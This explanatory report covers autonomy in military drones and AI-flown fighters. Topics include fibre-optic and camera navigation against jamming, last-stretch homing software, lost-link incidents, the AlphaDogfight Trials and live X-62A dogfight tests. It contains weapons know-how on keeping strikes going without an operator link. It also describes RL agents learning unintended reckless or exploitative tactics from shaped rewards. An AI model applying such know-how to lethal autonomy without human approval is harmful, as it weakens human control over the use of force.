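A drone can avoid using radio by unwinding a hair-thin glass fibre behind it. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator, and jammers cannot interrupt either. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented Russian FPV drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Ukraine had its own about a week later. By January 2026, fibre-guided drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Molloy, and there have since been reports of 40 to 50 kilometres or more. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

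The cable can snag on trees or tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. The spool also adds weight. In 2025, Jajcay put the price of a drone with 10 kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio-controlled one. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, cable-guided drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

Flying a drone by fibre-optic cable preserves more human control than any other response to jamming, because the operator sees the target and can steer the drone away until the moment of impact. It is also the least useful response for a fighter jet. A jet flying at 300 metres a second would use up 50 kilometres of fibre in under three minutes, and the fibre might not survive the first hard turn.

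### Finding the way by camera

Long-range drones need another way to find their position when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Before take-off, the crew loads satellite images and terrain data into the drone's computer. In flight, a camera photographs the ground, and software matches the photographs to the stored data to work out the drone's position. Between matches, the software can estimate how far the drone has moved by tracking how features on the ground shift from one frame to the next.

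CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones use this method to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their planned routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, chosen to avoid air defences. The method depends on seeing enough detail below. Skydio's version at first worked only under 30 metres, because the view from higher up had too few distinct features. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. A fighter at 10,000 metres, above cloud or open sea, would see much less detail.

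A drone that can navigate by itself may still need a person to steer the final approach. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steered the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator stayed in contact with the drone.

### Software that finishes the attack

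FPVs are most likely to lose their signal in the last few hundred metres, where hills and buildings block the radio and many targets carry their own jammers. Jajcay's team sometimes overcame this by making the drone climb, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it in. Last-stretch homing uses software to guide the drone to the target after the signal is lost.

The operator flies the drone to the area and finds a target in the video. With a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the operator then flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One program follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. Both programs carry on if jamming cuts the link. Small Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further out no longer needs the link when it enters that radius.

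A similar system, the VGI-9, also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction so that it can cross a jammed area and regain contact on the far side. The operator looks for a target only after contact returns. After lock-on, the operator can make small corrections while the link lasts.

CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 20% without such guidance and 70 to 80% with it. These figures are estimates shared by interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not results from a controlled trial, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. A "hit" means a strike within a reasonable radius, which may not disable a tank. The 10 to 20% baseline may be too low for good crews, since CSIS elsewhere gives 30 to 50% for highly skilled operators and Jajcay's team achieved 43% without homing.

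Results for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module suggest a smaller gain. It hit the target in all of its first 10 trial launches, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, but the brigade that then bought 100 modules reported success in only about half of its first 20 combat uses. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30 and 70%. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "still raw" and said it worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, an industry figure, said in the same article that fibre-optic cable was far more effective.

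After those early tests, homing software came into wide use on FPVs in 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). From spring 2026, these larger drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front.

In both the VGI-9 and the TFL-1, a person picks the target before the software takes over. The strike usually follows soon after. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1 guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, which takes about half a minute at 60 kilometres an hour. Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can operate alone for up to 3 kilometres, or three minutes at that speed. In that time, a bus could pull up beside a targeted truck, and an operator whose link had failed could not call off the attack.

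### Have drones chosen their own targets?

The best-known case comes from Libya, where forces allied with the government in Tripoli used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020, according to a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not establish that any particular Kargu-2 was in that mode when it attacked, or that one had killed anyone. In 2023 the developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the Scout had, on a small scale, attacked targets without an operator. This claim has not been independently confirmed.

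CSIS concluded in March 2025 that drones in Ukraine did not usually find, select and attack targets by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. In Molloy's interviews, which run into 2026, one participant said that drones are "not going to decide themselves on choosing and engaging a target", citing legal barriers. Another said that manufacturers were working on fully autonomous interceptors but "are not there yet".

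Interviews are good evidence of what most units do, but they can miss rare exceptions. Some drones may already be able to choose their own targets. According to CSIS, ZIR's developer uses open-source autopilot software that lets a crew upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without any communication. A video of the strike would look much the same whether a person or a program had picked the target. Leaving aside radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy, some drones have plausibly chosen their own targets in combat, but no public case proves it.

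### Jets that lost contact

The most famous loss of an uncrewed jet came in December 2011, when Iran obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance aircraft. Iranian television showed it largely intact, American officials confirmed they had lost one, and President Obama said the United States had asked for it back. How it came down is still disputed.

Iranian media first reported that the armed forces had shot down the American drone. Officials later credited an electronic warfare unit. An unnamed Iranian engineer then told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and fed it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

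Parts of the engineer's story are technically possible. In 2012 a University of Texas team used false navigation signals to mislead a small civilian helicopter drone. But American military aircraft can use encrypted navigation signals, which are much harder to fake, and Iran has published no evidence that would prove or disprove the account. An intact airframe could result from a controlled landing under false guidance or from a fault followed by a glide onto flat ground.

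On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large uncrewed combat jet, near Kostiantynivka in Ukraine, and the wreckage fell on territory that Ukraine held. Many analysts concluded that the operators had lost control and that the fighter destroyed the S-70 to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Russia gave no public explanation, so any loss of control could have been caused by jamming, a software fault or damage. If the analysts are right, the last safeguard after the operators lost control was a pilot close enough to shoot the aircraft down.

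The recent fighting involving Iran adds little evidence because it does not show how an uncrewed fighter behaves when its data link fails. In June 2025 Israel acknowledged losing a drone over Iran to a surface-to-air missile, and interference with satellite navigation disrupted shipping around the Gulf. In early 2026 the United States attacked Iran with LUCAS, a cheap propeller-driven drone modelled on the Shahed.

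### Drones against drones

Uncrewed jets are already common over Ukraine, but they are strike drones, not fighters. Russia now sends jet-powered versions of its long-range drones, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in December 2026 that Ukrainian forces were shooting down 80% of them (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

Ukraine increasingly stops long-range drones with interceptor drones, which cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each. Radar finds the target, and an operator steers the interceptor towards it by video. Ukrainian crews first used remotely operated interceptors to destroy Shaheds in March 2026. By April, the defence minister said, operators could sit hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Remote operation keeps a human in the loop and out of danger, but it makes every interception depend on a long chain of communications.

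Russia has begun fitting some Shahed-type drones with rear-mounted jammers meant to block the interceptors chasing them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. An American analyst called the early results mixed. As an interceptor closes in, it gets nearer to the jammer while its operator stays far away, so the link between interceptor and operator is easiest to jam just before impact.

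A link can also fail without an enemy jammer. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, and Russia soon found it harder to hit supply lines at long range, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Starlink disruptions in October threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. An air force that sent its approvals to attack through a commercial satellite network would depend on the company that runs it as well as on the radio link.

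### What carries over to fighters

These loss rates do not carry over to CCAs, because Jajcay's drones had cheap analogue radios and flew close to the ground, where terrain blocked the signal. A CCA will have an encrypted, frequency-hopping link and often a clear line of sight to a controller in a nearby jet. Better links have already done well in Ukraine. In 2024 the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, flew successfully on a test range with seven powerful jammers running at once. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and located an air-defence battery for a rocket strike. This account comes from CSIS's discussions with the manufacturer, and the V-BAT was searching for a ground target, not fighting other aircraft.

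Last-stretch homing carries over only partly to combat aircraft. It resembles the seeker in a fire-and-forget missile, but the Ukrainian systems were built for much slower targets. The VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, while a fighter can fly at 1,080 kilometres an hour and turn in three dimensions. A camera can also distinguish a tank from a truck, but at long range it may not be able to tell apart two fighters of the same type on opposite sides.

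Friendly jamming would probably be a problem for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) too. In 2025 the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. Air forces also jam enemy radars and radios during an attack, so jamming from a friendly aircraft could cut a CCA off from its controller. Planners can reserve frequencies and give warning, but Jajcay's team found that the warning does not always come.

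Predictable lost-link behaviour is a more serious weakness, because encryption does not hide it. Secret's unit only had to watch what a drone did when the signal disappeared. Fighters fly less often than mass-produced drones, so an enemy would have fewer chances to learn how they behave, but each fighter is worth much more effort to study.

Air forces may also struggle to keep up with changes in drones and countermeasures. One of Molloy's interviewees said these change every week, and major modifications to Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks. If an air force needs months to test and approve each change to an armed aircraft's lost-link rules, an enemy could learn the old rules and exploit them before the new ones are ready.

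## Simulated dogfights between AI and human pilots

The homing software on Ukrainian drones only has to steer towards a target that a person has picked. In a dogfight, the target turns, climbs and tries to shoot back, so the software has to keep choosing new manoeuvres. Since the 1950s, researchers have worked on programs that could do this. Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Most of the training happens in simulators.

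Pope, Ide and colleagues built one such AI agent as Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020 as a forerunner to its Air Combat Evolution programme. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent in detail.

### What the agent receives and controls

The simulator sends the agent a list of numbers 50 times per simulated second, giving the position, speed and attitude (which way the aircraft points and tilts) of both F-16s, along with details of the agent's own engine and control surfaces. A neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, converts the list into settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Engineers call this way of turning observations into controls a policy. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second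 later.

An untrained policy moves the controls more or less at random. As the fights go on, the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Lockheed's version also gave a small reward for varied actions, so that the agent kept trying alternatives instead of settling on the first tactic that worked.

The agent has no trigger. The simulator takes health away from an aircraft whenever its opponent holds it inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet (150 and 910 metres) ahead of the opponent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the formula is:

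damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

A target loses all its health in one second at 500 feet and in two seconds at 1,750 feet.

The agent would learn very little at first from a reward for damage alone, because an untrained agent rarely points its nose at a moving jet. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps towards a shot, a practice called reward shaping. One gave the agent up to 1 point for flying behind the opponent and pointing at it, and subtracted a point for flying in front of it. Others penalised the agent for flying too low or entering the opponent's gun cone.

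### How a reward can make an agent reckless

DeMay, White and colleagues ran the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), they warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designers did not intend.

As an invented example, suppose an agent earns 20 points for each second it holds its gun on the opponent and loses 20 points if the opponent shoots it down. Two jets approach nose to nose. If the agent flies straight on, it can expect to hold its gun on the opponent for two seconds, but it has a 45% chance of being shot down. If it turns aside and tries to get behind the opponent, it can expect only one second, but the risk falls to 10%. The table gives the expected score for each choice, first with the 20-point penalty and then with a 100-point penalty.

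| Choice | Penalty of 20 points | Penalty of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight on | 40 − (0.45 × 20) = 31 | 40 − (0.45 × 100) = −5 |
| Turn aside | 20 − (0.10 × 20) = 18 | 20 − (0.10 × 100) = 10 |

Training with the small penalty pushes the agent towards the head-on attack, even though it gets shot down nearly half the time, while training with the large one pushes it to turn aside. The agent's choice changes when the penalty is about 57 points. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how much risk the aircraft will take, perhaps months before any fight.

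In training, Lockheed's engineers gave two of their policies a reward that depended on where the agent's nose pointed but not on which aircraft was behind the other. Both policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

### Practice opponents and layers

An agent that trains against a single opponent may learn tricks that don't work against others. DeMay and colleagues therefore trained their own test agents through self-play, in which an agent fights earlier copies of itself. Once the newest version wins often enough, the program adds a frozen copy of it to the pool of opponents and continues training. The program picks strong opponents more often than weak ones but keeps some variety. Pope and colleagues used 30 different opponents as well as self-play, starting with easy ones that followed a script.

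Lockheed's agent had two layers. The lower layer contained three separately trained policies: one tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, another went for close, damaging shots that could leave it exposed, and the third held a safer firing position even if each shot did less damage. The upper layer was another network, which picked one of the three policies ten times a second. Training took up to a month for the lower policies and up to a week for the upper network.

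The layered design improved the agent's performance. In 100 test fights against the aggressive shooter on its own, the full agent won 65 and lost 16. Against the cautious shooter, it won 62 and lost 26. The rest were draws.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams, from a four-person firm to major defence contractors, spent less than a year preparing their agents, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). After two earlier rounds, they met online for the finals on 18–20 August 2020. Every agent flew a simulated F-16 armed only with a gun.

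On the first day, the teams fought five kinds of opponent built by the laboratory, including a "zombie" that flew like a cruise missile. They fought each other on the second day, and the best four advanced to a knockout round. Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, beat Aurora Flight Sciences and then Lockheed Martin, which had beaten PhysicsAI. In *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, Trevithick (2020) describes Heron's win over second-ranked Lockheed as a major upset.

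Heron's agent then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who served in the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had graduated from the Air Force's elite weapons instructor course. Banger flew wearing a virtual reality headset. The agent won 5–0, and Banger scored no hits, according to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

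Heron's agent had far more practice than any pilot could get, but the published figures are inconsistent. *AI Versus Ace* reports 4 billion dogfights, or roughly 12 years of combat experience. Twelve years is only about 380 million seconds, so each fight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The 4 billion may instead be a count of decisions, since an agent making ten decisions a second would take between 12 and 13 years to make that many.

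### How Heron's agent won

Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents and shot first. Sandboxx News quotes Ben Bell, a Heron engineer, who said the agent won many exchanges because its aim stayed within one degree while the other aircraft's aim drifted outside that limit.

The damage formula made these head-on passes decisive. The aircraft exceeded 500 miles per hour (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). Two jets flying at each other at that speed cross the gun's whole range in 1.7 seconds. With perfect aim, one pass would remove about 85% of the opponent's health, so even a small lapse in aim could settle the fight.

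Lockheed's agent lost the final to Heron's, although it scored 7% more shots. Its shots came from further away and did less damage. Within 800 feet of its opponent, it tended to stop attacking and set itself up for the next pass, but it was often shot down first. Pope and colleagues suspect that it learned this habit in training, where they had given the practice aircraft ten times the normal health so that each fight would contain more shooting. The agent seems to have learned that it could wait with little risk.

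"Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds. When Banger tried to dodge the head-on attacks, the agent twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could. In the fifth round he instead used hard turns to gain distance, which prolonged the fight, but the agent still won.

### What the score leaves open

The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position and movement, with no sensor error. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor quoted by Sandboxx News, said the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the other pilot is doing, often from tiny changes in how the aircraft is turning. Heron's agent never had to do this. The organisers tried to make the contest fair by giving Banger the same information through his headset, with an icon that pointed to an opponent out of view and a red flash when he was under fire. But he still had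 to look at the display and interpret it, and even Bell said the headset put him at a disadvantage.

The simulated gun was also unrealistically good. Pressman compares it to a laser beam. A real shell takes nearly a second to travel 3,000 feet, so the pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target. Simulated shots arrived instantly, and at 3,000 feet they counted as hits even if the aim was off by about 52 feet (16 metres), more than an F-16's wingspan.

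Human pilots watching the contest noted that Heron's head-on attacks would break the safety rules for real training flights. The simulator may not have penalized collisions, since Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose all health, taking gun damage or dropping below 1,000 feet. If it didn't, the agents had no reason to learn to avoid collisions.

The agent also faced just one person. An agent with only a 55% chance of winning each round would win five straight about one time in 20. The fights were too one-sided for 55% to be likely against Banger, but they are weak evidence of how the agent would do against other pilots. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. That makes it less likely that Heron's win was a quirk of one program, but the graduate was apparently the same pilot, so the result doesn't show how AI would do against others.

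Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, said the AI had beaten a pilot in a "limited environment" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

### Why the result still matters

The agent's precision and quick reactions would also be advantages in a real aircraft. In the quarter of a second that a person takes to react to a simple signal, software that issues 50 commands a second has issued 12. Software also doesn't get tired, and it isn't affected by hard turns, which drain blood from a pilot's head. The simulator spared Banger this effect in the last round, when he made several turns at nine times the force of gravity.

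In a real aircraft, the size of the aiming advantage would depend on the sensors. At a range of 3,000 feet, misplacing the target by 52 feet sideways would use up the whole one-degree margin. At 500 feet, an error of just under 9 feet would do the same. The contest shows that reinforcement learning can produce expert manoeuvring when the software knows where the opponent is, but it was not designed to test how well an aircraft could locate the opponent. AI agents have since flown mock dogfights in real aircraft so often that Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* calls such flights routine.

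How recklessly an agent flies is partly a matter of choice. Bell said that Heron's agent gave equal weight to hurting the opponent and protecting itself, and would accept a 51% chance of a kill in a head-on pass. If it lost its own jet in the other 49% of cases, it would survive three such passes about 13% of the time. No air force would accept those odds with a pilot aboard, but if an uncrewed jet costs a third as much as the crewed fighter it attacks, a commander might see even odds as a bargain. Bell added that engineers could adjust the agent to value its own safety more highly.

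### Team fights within visual range

More recent studies have moved from duels to team fights. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mixed teams of simulated F-16s and slower A-4 Skyhawks. Like Lockheed's agent, their system had two layers. A "commander" network assigned each aircraft to attack, manoeuvre for position or defend, and a separate policy for each task flew the aircraft.

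Across 1,000 fights at each team size, the layered agents won 90% of three-against-three battles, 87% of five-against-five and 83% of ten-against-ten. Their opponents used the same kinds of flying policy but picked between them at random, choosing to attack 70% of the time. The win rates therefore show how much it helps to choose a tactic that fits the situation, but not how the agents would do against a team that also chose well.

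The researchers also tested an agent without layers, which won no battles and lost 94% to 98%. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of layers, because this agent also lacked the step-by-step training that the layered agents received.

The commander received data on only the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft, though this data appears to have been exact. There were no missiles, and the gun favoured the shooter even more than the one in AlphaDogfight did. It reached 3.5 kilometres and had an 80% chance of destroying a target in each hundredth of a second, so three hundredths of a second of fire gave a 99% chance of a kill.

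No human flew in these battles, but the same group has built a link to a widely used military simulator that would let humans take part (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025, *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*).

According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Fighter Pilots Routinely Defeat Human Pilots in Simulated Dogfights* (2021), China has reported that its military's AI systems consistently outperform human pilots in simulated combat and learn from each fight. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, so it is much weaker evidence than a contest that the public could watch. Chinese researchers have also reported that an AI-flown drone beat a human-flown drone in a real dogfight, according to Chen's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*.

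### Fights beyond visual range

An agent that fights beyond visual range has to manage its radar and a limited number of missiles, and a minute or more may pass before it is clear whether a decision was right.

In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained an agent to fly simulated F-16s in two-against-two combat. Each aircraft had a radar, a data link and six missiles, and the sides started 20 to 60 nautical miles (37 to 111 kilometres) apart. The agent chose a heading and speed about every five seconds. Ordinary written rules handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

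Training rewarded the aircraft as a team for pointing at opponents that were pointing away and for flying faster than them. In early trials with individual rewards, the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left gaps in the formation. With the team reward, they covered each other without being instructed to. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

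The pilots only watched, and the study gives no win rates. A fight ended as soon as either side lost an aircraft, so a short one could be a victory or a defeat. Dantas and colleagues argue that short fights with high rewards were decisive wins rather than early losses, but the reward measured angles and speeds, not kills. The aircraft also stayed at a constant height and faced opponents that followed fixed rules. The result shows that a team reward can produce sensible-looking cooperation, but not that the agent would beat a competent enemy.

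The cooperation also depended on both aircraft receiving a shared picture of the whole fight, which real jets would have to build over a data link. The study did not test what would happen if jamming left each aircraft with only its own part of that picture.

Chinese researchers have built a similar training environment. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free simulator for fights beyond visual range. Sun works at a civilian university in Beijing and Tan at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. The simulated aircraft include the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. Agents get incomplete information and can train against scripted opponents. The team experiments checked that standard training methods work in the simulator. They are evidence of growing research capacity but don't show how well Chinese agents fight.

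### Missing, late and noisy data

Some simulators give agents better information than a real jet would have. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), each aircraft receives 19 numbers, including the distance and approach speed of the nearest incoming missile. Many real warning sensors detect a missile's radar or heat without measuring its distance, so a pilot might know only its direction.

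Dantas and colleagues measured the effect of missing data in a separate experiment. A Brazilian pilot flew 30 simulated ground attacks, and the researchers trained networks to copy the pilot's control movements. The best network, which had a memory of previous moments, accounted for 97% of the variation in those movements with full data and 67% without speeds, accelerations and similar quantities. A simpler network without memory fell from 73% to 32%. Memory helps a network fill gaps in its data, but even the best network lost a lot of accuracy on an unopposed manoeuvre.

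Engineers can prepare an agent for imperfect data by training it on such data. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a small interceptor with sensor noise and varied its simulated aircraft characteristics by up to 15% in either direction. In one example flight, the interceptor detected its target 0.06 seconds late. It flew at 33 metres a second at most, so it moved no more than about two metres in that time. A fighter at 300 metres a second would move 18 metres, which is more than the aiming margin at the far end of AlphaDogfight's gun range, so its software would need to predict the movement to aim accurately. The interceptor's policy also moved the rudder rapidly back and forth, which swung the aircraft's nose from side to side.

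Real sensors also produce far more data than an agent can easily use. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that they could send an aircraft's computer megabits every second, and that designers have to decide how to condense this before the agent receives it. If the condensed data omits a contact or merges two aircraft into one, even a perfect policy will respond to the wrong situation.

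An agent can also learn tactics that don't suit the enemy's actual equipment. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out in *BVR Gym* that small changes in equipment can drastically alter the outcome of a fight. An agent trained against missiles with a range of 80 kilometres might turn away too late from one with a range of 100, and the true range is usually secret.

The choice of computer hardware can also affect who wins a simulated dogfight. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. The differences were around one part in a million, but the network made 50 decisions a second, so they built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. To address this, the team rounded the network's inputs and outputs. An air force that tests an agent on one computer and installs it on another would have to check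 for the same problem. Even so, Saab has flown simulation-trained agents in a Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*.

### Training an agent to wait for approval

In Sun and Tan's simulator, the agent chooses its heading, height and speed and also decides when to release a weapon. In AlphaDogfight, the gun worked automatically whenever the geometry was right. Neither simulation required a person to approve the shot.

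An air force could add human approval after training by blocking the weapon release command until a person approves the shot, but the agent would then be flying under conditions it had not trained for. An agent that has learned to shoot as soon as it can may fly straight at the enemy, because in training an immediate shot could end the danger. If approval takes five seconds, two jets closing at 600 metres a second get three kilometres closer during the wait, and the enemy may fire first.

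Designers could instead include approval delays, refusals and jammed links in the training, so that the agent learns to stay safe while it waits. In Dantas and colleagues' design, the learned part chooses only heading and speed, which would make it easier to keep the decision to fire separate. A designer could then change the firing rules without retraining the learned part, although it might still need retraining to suit the new rules.

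## Flight tests of AI-flown fighters

Since December 2022, AI agents have flown American F-16s, a Swedish Gripen and some of the new uncrewed jets. The F-16s and the Gripen each carried a safety pilot who could take over from the agent. A simulator can give an agent perfect information, and crashes there are harmless, but in real flight sensors make errors, the aircraft never handles exactly as the computer model predicts, and a collision can kill people.

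Over time, testers have used more realistic opponents and given the agents more realistic information about them.

| Test | AI-flown aircraft | Opponent | How the agent located the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | Simulated data |
| September 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Data supplied by the F-16 |
| June 2025 | Gripen E | Crewed Gripen D | Its own sensors, plus outside data in some runs |
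| April 2026 | X-62A | Crewed T-38 | An infrared sensor |

### A real aircraft against simulated opponents

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. An upgrade in 2022 gave it new software and much more computing power, according to the Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

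AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to CSIAC's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet*. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought simulated opponents one-on-one beyond visual range, and agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew dogfights, also against simulated opponents.

The opponents were simulated, so there was no risk of colliding with them, and the team could concentrate on whether agents trained on a model of the F-16 could fly a real one. The agents did so less than three years after DARPA's first agents had flown simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop reported that the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but found some differences from the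 simulated results.

The F-16's existing flight control software helped the agents fly the aircraft. The F-16 is unstable by design, and without constant computer corrections it would not return to steady flight after a disturbance. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that DARPA's agents moved the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would, and the flight control system converted these inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Search doubts that an agent could succeed by moving the surfaces directly.

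Before each live flight, teams tested their agents in a software-only simulation and then in one that included aircraft hardware. Learning the programme's software often took months, but a team from the Air Force and MIT trained and flew a new type of neural network within six months.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The AI agents flying it flew defensively at first, then attacked, and later met the other jet nose to nose. In some fights they started at a disadvantage. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents.

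The jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably their closing speed, since two jets flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each would close at that rate. At 2,000 feet they were close enough for a gun attack under the AlphaDogfight rules.

The agents in AlphaDogfight had not learned the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. For the real flights, the team trained and tested agents on avoiding collisions, staying clear of the ground and keeping within the aircraft's limits. It also tested them on rules for using weapons, such as having a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*.

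Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said that trusting an agent meant finding that it could achieve the aim of a dogfight while following the rules. He also said that some of the agents' behaviour differed from what the team had expected, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). An agent that follows the rules can still surprise its supervisor, because many manoeuvres satisfy the same rules.

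The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Engineers sometimes loaded changes while the jet was waiting to take off, and pilots could switch between versions of an agent in the air. This let the team correct problems quickly, but it also means that the flights did not all test the same software.

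Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is a good result for a first attempt, but 21 flights is a short record. Even if pilots needed to take over on one flight in eight, there would be about a 6% chance of 21 flights in a row without a takeover. An air force with 1,000 uncrewed jets would need far stronger evidence, because it would fly 21 sorties in a morning.

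### The missing score

Officials declined to say how often the AI won, citing "national security reasons", according to Defense One. Hefron said the main purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely. No official win rate appears to have become public. DARPA gave none in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) or when it looked back on the flights in July 2026 (DARPA, 2026).

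In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that in DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed fighters, the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It isn't clear whether he meant real flights, simulations or both.

In May 2024 Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A, with a safety pilot behind him, against an F-16 whose pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall pressed a button to start the automation in each of 10 or 12 set-ups, using three versions of the AI in rotation. "It was roughly an even fight," Kendall said, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot but added that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

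If the AI won six of 12 fights, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The three versions may also have differed in skill, and each would have flown only about four fights. Kendall judged the fights from inside the aircraft and strongly supported the programme. Still, an even result in the air is much less one-sided than Heron's 5–0 win in the simulator.

Kendall said in 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose," arguing that a pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act while AI takes a microsecond. The gap is smaller for at least some agents, since Lockheed's agent in AlphaDogfight issued a command every 20,000 microseconds (0.02 seconds).

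That advantage matters most in a dogfight, but Kendall also said that CCAs are better suited to long-range attacks. In the earlier example of two jets approaching from 60 kilometres apart, a person had more than a minute to approve a shot. Software could do all the manoeuvring in that time without having to choose the target.

A clearer claim of an AI victory in real flight comes from Chinese military researchers, who reported in 2023 that an AI-flown drone had beaten a human-flown one, as Chen described. Both drones were small, so the human had to fly by remote control. A remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft move and must rely on images sent over a link, with a delay that an AI agent aboard the drone avoids.

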